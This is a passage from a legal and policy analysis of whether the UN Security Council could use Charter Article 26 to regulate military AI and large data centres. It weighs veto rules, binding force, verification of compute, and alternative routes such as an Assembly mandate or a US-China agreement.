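The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction includes future weapons comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or the other weapons it lists. At first sight, this seems to cover AI.

A single autonomous drone plainly fails the test for a weapon of mass destruction, but a very large swarm might pass it. The Hiroshima bomb had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. If half the drones in a swarm each killed one person, an attacker would need between 140,000 and 280,000 of them to kill as many, which is no longer far-fetched after the war in Ukraine. Rifles have killed far more people than atomic bombs and nobody calls them weapons of mass destruction, but 200,000 rifles need 200,000 people to fire them, whereas a handful of people might launch the swarm. The argument for including swarms is therefore credible, but only for a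 system that someone could actually use on that scale.

A targeting system does not meet the definition because the destruction comes from the bombs it directs. A civilian model is excluded before its destructive effect is even considered, because it is not a weapon. If someone used the model to make a lethal virus, the weapon would be the virus, which is already on the list.

Governments have been unwilling to use the open-ended clause even for things clearly meant as weapons. *Dionysian Disarmament* (Fry 2008), a study of the Council's coercive disarmament measures, recounts that the Soviet Union tried in 1979 to add particle beams, infrasonic devices and certain electromagnetic weapons. Western governments replied that a ban on weapons nobody had yet put into service would be too vague to verify. Fry finds no sign that the definition has since grown to include them. A proposal to add AI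 would meet the same objection, and more strongly, because AI is harder to define than a particle beam.

An AI weapon that does not meet the definition of a weapon of mass destruction still falls under Article 26 as a conventional weapon, because the definition divided the world's armaments between two commissions and the article covers both groups. Meeting the definition would mainly help with action under Chapter VII, because the Council has already described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace.

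| System | Is it an armament? | Does it meet the 1948 definition? | Could an Article 26 plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Only, arguably, as a very large swarm | Yes |
| Military targeting system | Probably, if an army built or adapted it to direct weapons | No | Probably |
| Civilian frontier model | No | No | Only so far as controlling weapons requires it |

### Whether a plan binds anyone

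If a plan bound the members as soon as the Council adopted it, there would be no reason to submit it to them. Governments understood this in 1946, when they wrote in resolution 41 (I) that they expected the plans to lead to treaties that each state would ratify. Time magazine's report of the vote accurately described the members as asking the Council to "frame treaties".

A lawyer could argue, however, that the Council may simply decide on a plan and that all members must then obey it. Members promise in Article 25 to carry out the Council's "decisions", and the International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that this promise extends beyond Chapter VII. The Court also held that the Council's powers are not limited to the specific ones listed in Article 24, which omits the chapter containing Article 26.

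*Constitution of the United Nations* (Ross, 1950), an early legal analysis of the Charter, explains that the Charter uses "decision" in two senses. In the voting rules, it covers anything the Council adopts, including a recommendation. Elsewhere it means something legally binding. A Council vote to adopt a plan is therefore a decision in the first sense, but the plan is not necessarily binding. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice determined whether a resolution was binding by looking at its wording and the Charter provisions behind it. The relevant provision here, Article 26, is about submitting proposals.

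Ross argued that because the Council acts on members' behalf under Article 24, they had given up the right to resist even its recommendations politically. Few governments have behaved as if that were true, and it would make the Charter's distinction between recommending and deciding nearly useless. A plan under Article 26 is a proposal, so a state can reject it without breaking any rule.

### Adding force through Chapter VII

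The Council could make parts of a plan compulsory by a separate decision. It would first need to make a finding under Article 39, most likely of a threat to the peace, and could then order measures under Article 41. Under Article 103, members' duty to carry out these measures prevails over their obligations under other treaties. The International Court of Justice accepted this, at least provisionally, when Libya challenged Council sanctions in 1992.

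Many writers deny that the Council can limit a state's weapons without its consent. They rely on the Court's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which held that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those it has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". Fry argues that they underrate the discretion members gave the Council when they joined. His argument is stronger, because the Charter is itself a treaty and every member has accepted Article 25. The Court was also deciding a different question, whether Nicaragua's military build-up could justify American action against it. The Council had imposed no limit on Nicaragua.

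The Council's practice supports Fry too. In 2006 it required North Korea to observe the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal. Fry identifies five methods the Council has used, ranging from reminding states of duties they already have to requiring them to join a treaty. He also notes that the cases are too few to establish a pattern, and most concerned a single country or region.

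The Council has wide discretion under Article 39 to decide what threatens the peace, and the threat need not be an invasion. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused it. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct it can trace, and AI makes it harder to identify the actors and trace their conduct. The Council would need to define the threat carefully. A finding that "artificial intelligence" threatens the peace would be too broad to justify any particular measure. The purpose of the measures would at least be clear if the finding concerned armed groups obtaining autonomous weapons, or models that give private users the means to make biological weapons.

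Suppose the Council submitted a plan to ban weapons that no person can stop, and 120 of the UN's 193 members ratified the resulting treaty. The other 73 could go on building such weapons. If the Council also found that transferring such weapons to armed groups threatened the peace, and ordered every state to prevent it, all 193 would have to obey. The 73 could still keep the weapons for their own armies.

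Fry sees nothing in Article 26 to stop the Council from imposing the whole ban on every state without a treaty, because in his view the Council has never had to use that article when weapons threaten the peace. Critics of resolution 1540 objected that new rules on weapons belong under Article 26, and that objection is harder to dismiss here. If the Council could impose a permanent system on every member whenever it declared a threat, the duty to submit plans would have no purpose. Chapter VII can probably support AI measures that respond to a stated danger, but a permanent ceiling on every state's military AI would stretch it much further.

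Another objection to covering civilian models is that Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and licensing software companies looks like such a matter. Kelsen, in *Limitations on the Functions of the United Nations*, treats this as an important restriction on everything the organisation does. Article 2(7) probably would not stop a plan, since a proposal that a government may refuse is hardly an intervention. It would not stop enforcement measures under Chapter VII either, because it exempts them.

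### Where the veto applies

The argument against a veto is that a plan commits nobody, so adopting one might count as a procedural matter.

Almost all the other evidence suggests that the veto applies to Article 26 decisions. The Charter's drafters placed the article under the heading "Functions and Powers", not under "Procedure". Ross, citing the memoirs of the wartime secretary of state Cordell Hull, notes that the original American draft required the permanent members to agree on four kinds of question, including the regulation of armaments and armed forces. The later formula replaced the four with a general rule, but there is no sign that anyone meant to exempt armaments. The sponsoring governments also argued that even a mild resolution could start a "chain of events" ending in enforcement. That argument is weak for a draft treaty on drones, though less so if the Council might later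 use Chapter VII to back the treaty.

In October 1949, the UN Security Council voted on a plan for a census of armaments. The plan would not have bound anyone without further steps, but the Council still treated the Soviet vote against it as a veto, even though the Council's president, an American, had every reason to say the veto did not apply. This is only one case, but it is the closest the Council has come to voting on an Article 26 plan, and it makes it very hard to argue that the veto would not apply to one.

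The power to create a body to draft a plan, however, comes from Article 29, on subsidiary organs, which is under the heading "Procedure". The sponsors' statement of June 1945 also treated setting up such bodies as procedural.

The difficulty is that a permanent member can use a "double veto", first vetoing the ruling that a matter is procedural and then the matter itself. The Soviet Union did this in 1948 to stop a sub-committee that would have heard evidence about the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. The tactic depended on the sponsors' statement, and the United Nations study of practice under Article 27 records that Council members disputed that statement's status. A United Nations report describes how an Assembly sub-committee tried to reduce the uncertainty by sorting 98 possible Council decisions by the voting rule that should apply to each. The permanent members never agreed to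 be bound by the results.

The tactic failed in 1959, when the Council voted ten to one to send a sub-committee to examine the situation in Laos. The president ruled the vote procedural, and the sub-committee went ahead despite Soviet protests that the decision was illegal. Permanent members have lost other procedural votes since, as in February 2022, when Russia could not stop the Council from calling an emergency session of the Assembly on Ukraine. Procedural votes have become fairly common, with 32 since 2000, including eight in 2024, according to Sievers and Daws in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*.

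The creation of the Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1947 does not settle whether a permanent member can veto a new committee, because the Soviet Union abstained. Nine votes should still be enough to create a committee that studies military AI and reports back. But a permanent member could veto the committee if it had power to inspect laboratories or demand information from governments, because the Council would then be doing more than organising its own work.

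### Neglect and repeal

A treaty can lapse through disuse only if the parties have tacitly agreed to abandon it, so years of inactivity matter only as evidence of that agreement. The Charter also has its own amendment procedure, and states have never used it to remove Article 26.

The best argument that the mandate has lapsed is based on how UN members have applied the Charter in practice. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, yet the Council has long adopted resolutions when one of them abstained. The International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971 because UN members generally had accepted it. If practice can change what the voting rule means, seventy years of leaving armaments to the General Assembly might have changed who is responsible for planning their regulation. Several permanent members came close to saying in 2008 that it had.

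But members accepted the practice on abstention openly and relied on it in vote after vote. They have neglected the task in Article 26 while continuing to cite the article, debating it in 2008 and recalling it in the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. When they consider a provision obsolete, they say so, as the General Assembly did in 1995 with the clauses on former enemy states. The panel that proposed removing the Military Staff Committee from Article 26 in 2004 would have left the rest of the article in place.

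UN officials also continue to track Article 26. The United Nations maintains a study of practice for each article of the Charter under a 1953 General Assembly mandate. The record of Council practice for 2022, which the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs published in Chinese in July 2025, still has a section, no longer than a page, on the Council's responsibility for arms regulation plans. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022) calls disarmament a "historic responsibility" of the Council under Article 26, which could mean that the responsibility is important or only that it is old.

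The mandate has therefore survived, but the Council has probably lost any claim to exclusive control over arms regulation, because it has not objected to decades of treaty negotiations in the Assembly and the Geneva conferences. It could still start work on an AI plan, but it could not order the experts drafting rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva to stop on the grounds that the subject belongs to the Council.

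### Whether the Council is breaking the law

If the duty still exists, the Council may be in breach of it. David Krieger, who helped found the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group in California, argued this around the Charter's fiftieth anniversary in 1995. He wrote that the Council had done "exactly nothing" to fulfil Article 26, and he blamed the five permanent members, since the others serve only two-year terms. He called each further day without a plan "an additional day of illegality" and attributed the inaction to the profits those five governments made from selling arms.

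Krieger was right that the task is not optional. Article 26 sets no deadline, but the Council can still breach its duty by delaying for decades.

He was wrong about the history, because the Council spent nearly three years on the subject in the 1940s and a majority voted for the one scheme that reached it. He also changed the meaning of the text by quoting the Council's responsibility as "formulating…a system for the regulation of armaments", which omits the words about plans and their submission to members. The Council is required only to propose a system to the members, and it could not produce a working one without their consent.

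The claim against the five governments individually is weaker than the claim against the Council. Article 26 places the duty on the Council as a body, and a government that votes against a particular plan is using a right the Charter gives it. A government that refused to consider any plan at all would be harder to defend, because members must carry out their Charter obligations in good faith. Krieger also placed too little blame on the elected members. If nine votes can create a drafting committee, the elected members and a few willing permanent ones could have created one in any of those years.

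He also argued that Washington was violating American law, since treaties are part of US law, but that does not follow. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the Charter's duty to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable in American courts, and a duty addressed to the Security Council is even further from anything an American court could order. His charge against the Military Staff Committee fails because the Council apparently never asked it for advice on armaments.

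The Council is probably in breach of its duty under Article 26, but nobody can enforce that duty, and no state can sue the Council. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and no permanent member could veto the request. The Assembly has lately been more willing to act when the Council is deadlocked. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives the example of the body the Assembly set up to gather evidence of crimes in Syria. An opinion that the Council had failed in its duty would embarrass its members but would not produce a plan, and the Court might well say only that the Council should begin work.

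### Whether the officers must take part

The Council is to formulate its plans "with the assistance of the Military Staff Committee". A strict reader would say that the drafters required this help, since they could have written "may consult", and that a plan written without it is defective. Fry suggests that the lack of this help may be one reason why the Council never used Article 26.

The strict reading would give each of the five permanent members a second veto. The committee's officers generally work by agreement, so if their refusal to help made a plan invalid, any one of these states could block it in a private meeting without giving a reason. It would be strange if the word "assistance" gave them that much power.

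When the Council created the Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1947, it gave the drafting to diplomats and let them propose studies for the Military Staff Committee. This is decent evidence that the committee does not have to draft the plan itself. It does not show that the Council can exclude the committee altogether, because the commission never finished a plan, and the Council could still have consulted the committee before adopting one.

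The International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion on UN expenses helps answer whether the Council can act without the Military Staff Committee's advice. Some governments had argued that the Council could not mount operations without the Article 43 agreements on troops, which had never been concluded. The Court refused to read the Charter as leaving the Council powerless without them. By the same reasoning, the Council should ask the committee for advice on an AI plan and set a reasonable deadline. If the committee sends nothing, the Council can proceed without it, and it can get technical advice from people who know more about software.

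### What the article adds to the Council's other powers

Without Article 26, the Council could still debate military AI, create a committee on it, recommend that states negotiate a treaty, and impose binding measures after finding a threat to the peace. The article adds no power to inspect or punish and does not limit the veto. Fry describes it as remaining in a "vestigial state", partly because the Council prefers to react to crises rather than plan ahead.

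Article 26 lets the Council act without a crisis. The Council can use its powers to settle disputes only when there is a dispute or a dangerous situation, and its coercive powers only when there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 26 it can draw up general rules for all states, including the five whose armies are furthest ahead with AI, without first accusing anyone of endangering the peace. Article 26 also weakens the argument, made by some governments, that arms control belongs only to the General Assembly, because it is the only Charter provision that expressly gives the Council a duty to plan arms control.

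Article 26's aim of the "least diversion" of human and economic resources to armaments may suit AI better than it suited tanks. Military AI competes with civilian uses for the same chips, electricity and engineers, so a plan could justify limits on the computing power that armed forces use by relying directly on that aim. No other provision on the Council's powers gives it an economic reason for limiting weapons.

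Under Article 26, the Council would have to consult the Military Staff Committee, and each state would be free to reject the resulting plan. A government that wanted binding rules within months would do better to ask the Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists. Article 26 is more useful to a government that wants the Council to draft a treaty and is prepared to wait for states to sign it.

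## What a Council plan for AI would require, and who would accept it

No state, scholar or institute appears to have proposed using Article 26 to regulate AI. Costa Rica has come closest, because its diplomats have separately called for an answer to Article 26 and for rules on military AI. Around the Charter's eightieth anniversary, Costa Rica's UN ambassador, Maritza Chan, said that Article 26 "still awaits our response", but she was speaking about the resources that governments devote to war. In speeches to the UN Disarmament Commission that did not mention Article 26, Ávila (2025) asked for binding instruments to ensure meaningful human control of new military technology, and Pizarro Campos (2026) said that no autonomous system should attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control".

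The plan below is therefore hypothetical. It follows the Charter's procedure from the first resolution to the first inspection, once for autonomous weapons and once for large data centres.

### From a resolution to an inspectorate

Suppose nine Council members vote to create a commission on AI and armaments, modeled on the 1947 commission, and give it a year to draft a plan. All fifteen Council members would sit on it. The Council would be wise to add a few other states, as the Atomic Energy Commission added Canada, because the supply of AI chips depends on a handful of companies, often in countries that are not on the Council. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three firms, two of them South Korean, make the fast memory those chips need.

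Taiwan would be the hardest case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so a plan that tracked chips could not work without Taiwan. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and China claims it as its territory. The World Trade Organization dealt with this by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory. The commission could try something similar, though China could veto the resulting plan.

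The commission would then need technical advice. Besides the Military Staff Committee, it could ask chip designers, university researchers and national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

Next the Council votes on the finished plan, and any permanent member can veto it. If the plan passes, a conference turns it into a treaty and each government decides whether to ratify. The negotiators would have to decide whose ratifications bring the treaty into force. If the United States and China both had to ratify first, either could delay the treaty indefinitely, which is roughly what has happened to the nuclear test ban. Otherwise, the treaty might take effect without the two countries it most needed to cover.

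Building an agency to check compliance also takes time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement for inspecting all the nuclear material in a country until the early 1970s. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it was opened for signature. Five years from the Council's first resolution to the first inspection would be quick.

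### A limit on autonomous weapons

The first version of the plan might ban weapons that choose and attack targets unless a person can stop the attack. It would also require a weapon that loses contact with its operator to break off its attack. Armies routinely jam each other's radio links, so without that rule a drone could lawfully attack with nobody able to stop it. Armies would probably resist the second rule most, because an enemy could then defeat their drones just by jamming them.

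Inspectors could check large uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, which come from identifiable factories in limited numbers. Governments could declare how many they hold, and the agency could pick a few at random, take them to a test range and jam them to see whether they break off an attack. It could also read contracts and training manuals. Small drones would be much harder to count. Ukraine alone builds more than a million a year, many of them from parts that hobbyists and farmers also buy.

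The bigger problem is that a test only establishes what the software did that day. The owner could load a different version that night without changing how the drone looks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with older arms control, which relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet good enough to provide comparable evidence. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each could watch the other do it. Observers could not confirm in the same way that a government had deleted every copy of a program.

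Targeting systems would be harder still, because they run on ordinary servers and inspectors would have almost nothing to count. The commission would also have to define human control, which Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, lists among the questions the Geneva talks have not resolved. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each. Inspectors could not determine from the records alone whether that counts as control, because it is a matter of judgement.

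A treaty like this would therefore depend heavily on governments' willingness to keep it. It can still be worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet most of its members appear to comply. But the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years, and a government that expected its rival to develop drones in secret would be reluctant to give up its own.

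### A register of large data centres

The second version would require governments to declare every AI data centre with more than 10 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and to admit inspectors to those above 100 MW. To stay within Article 26, the commission would have to tie these requirements to weapons, for instance by checking that nobody was training models to design pathogens.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had an estimated 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. About four-fifths of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They are accurate enough to show that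 New Carlisle is over the limit, but they would not settle a dispute about a site whose owner reported 90 MW.

Inspecting sites of this size looks manageable. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), the database behind the ranking, covered 75 sites in August. The threshold for selection was roughly 100 MW at full size, and lower outside the United States. Declarations would cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW.

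Satellites can reliably identify data centres only down to about 10 MW. A site that size runs about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of computing power, and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One automated classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1 MW the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

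Whether 10 MW is low enough depends on which training runs the plan is meant to prevent. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 operations but eight years to complete one of 10^27. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 10 MW threshold fits the loosest limit but is far too high for the strictest, which a 1 MW site could break in a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the strictest limit in its draft treaty, which would therefore monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, drawing about as much power as a few houses.

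The choice of unit for a threshold would also cause trouble. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW and the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts that computing power at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, although Colossus 2, an American site, has less than six times the electrical power. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. A threshold in megawatts would catch Chinese sites at less than half the computing power of American ones. China could reasonably ask for a threshold based on computing power instead, but inspectors could only apply it by going inside and identifying the chips.

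Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That rate is unlikely to last five years, but even half of it would multiply capacity by nearly 20 in that time. The treaty should let its members adjust the threshold without a new negotiation, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did when they added Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019. The treaty would also need to define a single site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than about 10 km apart that share an owner or operator. Under that rule, a company could avoid inspection by building two 90 MW halves 15 km apart.

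### Finding hidden sites and checking declared ones

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers using public sources have located the data centres that hold only 15 per cent of them, though they looked only for large sites, and have traced 15.7 million to an owner. After allowing for others that could probably be traced, Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips remain unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them, so the register could become reliable for future production while remaining incomplete for chips already sold.

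Inspectors at a declared site would have to find out what its chips were doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains why this is harder than inspecting a uranium plant. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the uranium's enrichment, but permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical trace.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six kinds of evidence to make up for this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually verify compliance by itself. For now, a determined government could probably get round the technical ones. The human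 ones need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The technical research is moving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms, and that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reported that a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among ordinary user requests. The best evasion method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and needed 93 per cent more computing for the same result. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) added measurements of the current drawn by a newer chip, the H200. These results are encouraging,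 but the researchers were testing their own methods, and a government hiding a weapons project in its own building would be much harder to catch.

Another approach is to record all the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores a short code computed from this traffic. The operator must later show that the work it declared matches the codes. This method would not find undeclared sites.

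Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. But companies will worry about trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

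Even perfect inspection would not establish whether the technical rule achieves its purpose, a question Baker and colleagues set aside. An agency might prove that a model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the model might still be able to help design a virus.

### What the permanent members would gain and lose

The largest data centres are overwhelmingly American, and China is the only other permanent member with an industry on a comparable scale. A plan would therefore have to suit those two governments first.

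The United States would give up little by declaring its sites, since anyone can already find most of them from satellite images and building permits. It would be much less willing to accept a ceiling on their size. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, illustrates what American advocates of export controls think is at stake. It estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Someone who considers that an unacceptable loss for the United States would probably not agree to equal limits for both countries.

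China's interests are nearly the opposite. An equal ceiling would suit China because it would restrain American companies long before Chinese ones. A freeze at present levels would make China's disadvantage permanent. Declarations would harm its interests by revealing how many chips it has, how good they are and whether any arrived in breach of American export controls. The Soviet Union objected to the 1949 census for a similar reason.

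Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might not need to ban chip sales to whole countries if outsiders could verify how exported chips were used. Under such a bargain, China would get chips, American companies would get customers, and Washington would learn how the chips were used. This seems the most promising basis for a register, because each government would gain something it cannot get alone. But a deal does not look close. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

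More of the permanent members are reluctant on autonomous weapons. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, reports that China, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI early in 2026. It also quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that while many delegations put human control first, Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed even non-binding General Assembly resolutions.

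They might still let an Article 26 plan pass by abstaining in the Council vote and then declining to ratify the treaty. This is the most likely way for a plan to pass, but it would leave the weapons of the strongest armies unregulated. The present American government might veto the plan anyway, since it has told the Council that it opposes global governance of AI.

### Governments without a veto, and the companies

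States outside the Council could object that five governments, chosen in 1945 and including the main developers of military AI, had shaped rules for everyone else. They could refuse the plan, but the treaty might make access to chips depend on joining. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence deliberately denies non-members the chips and factories they would need to develop dangerous systems. Pizarro Campos insisted that any framework must preserve developing countries' access to civilian uses.

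Not all poorer countries want the Council to stay out. In the September 2025 debate, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", according to the United Nations transcript, but he asked the Council to champion guidelines for AI in peacekeeping and security operations, as long as all member states took part in setting the standards. Somalia was an elected member of the Council at the time, which may have made the Council look more useful.

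A commission could answer some of these objections by giving seats to states from each region. The register would also be fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because inspections that begin at 100 MW would mostly affect the United States and China, and would hardly affect Africa. The Assembly would therefore be more likely to support the plan, but the United States and China would have more reason to veto it.

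Private companies complicate both versions. According to Garcia, they create most military AI, which armies then adapt, and they own nearly all the largest data centres. A treaty binds governments, so each one would have to pass laws compelling its companies to admit inspectors, and companies have influence over those laws. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned the US Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. An agreement that also bound China would weaken that argument, but it would not make companies more willing to accept inspections. They could also build new data centres in countries outside the treaty, unless the treaty controlled where chips could go.

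### The other routes

Governments that want limits on AI have at least four alternatives to Article 26. The table compares them on how fast they could work, whether they would cover the leading powers, what legal force they would have and how legitimate other states would find them.

| Route | Speed | Leading powers | Legal force | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 plan | Five years or more | Involved from the start, but can veto or refuse to ratify | None until states ratify a treaty | Mixed |
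| Assembly mandate for a treaty | One to four years | Likely to stay out | Binding on states that ratify | Strongest |
| Treaty among willing states | One to four years | Likely to stay out at first | Binding on its members | Good among members, weaker if it penalises others |
| US-China agreement | Months for a statement, years for inspections | Covers the two that matter most | Only political so far | Weak elsewhere |
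| Council resolution on non-state actors | Months | Covered, if none of them vetoes | Binding on every state at once | Disputed |

An Assembly mandate is the obvious choice for autonomous weapons if the Geneva talks fail. Garcia notes that the Assembly could act by a two-thirds majority, but that the major military powers might not take part. The treaty banning nuclear weapons came about this way. The Assembly authorised negotiations in December 2016, delegates finished the text the following July, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

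Willing states can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did when they agreed the 1997 landmine ban in about fourteen months. That approach might work for small autonomous weapons, which many countries make and which could acquire a similar stigma. It would achieve much less with data centres, because a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the largest ones.

The United States and China have made more progress on AI with each other than through the Security Council. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military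 AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. These agreements include no verification, but the first American-Soviet agreements on nuclear arms, in the early 1970s, also had no inspectors on the ground and relied on satellites and other intelligence.

Britain is trying to bring the two powers into an agreement with a wider group. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The G20 can act within a year, but its declarations are political commitments and most UN members have no seat. Krasodomski,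 in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. If they declined to join, the compact would have little effect on the largest models.

A resolution on non-state actors would have the best chance in the Council itself. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after President Bush requested it. A successor could require every state to keep autonomous weapons away from armed groups and to outlaw the private use of AI to develop biological weapons. The permanent members would give up nothing they want to keep. But the resolution would not restrict their own military AI, and many governments would object to the Council legislating again.

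The best prospect for limits on the leading powers themselves is an agreement between the United States and China that other states later join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began similarly. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in Geneva, other governments negotiated changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the result the following June. The Security Council contributed a short resolution that month, welcoming promises by three of its permanent members to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.
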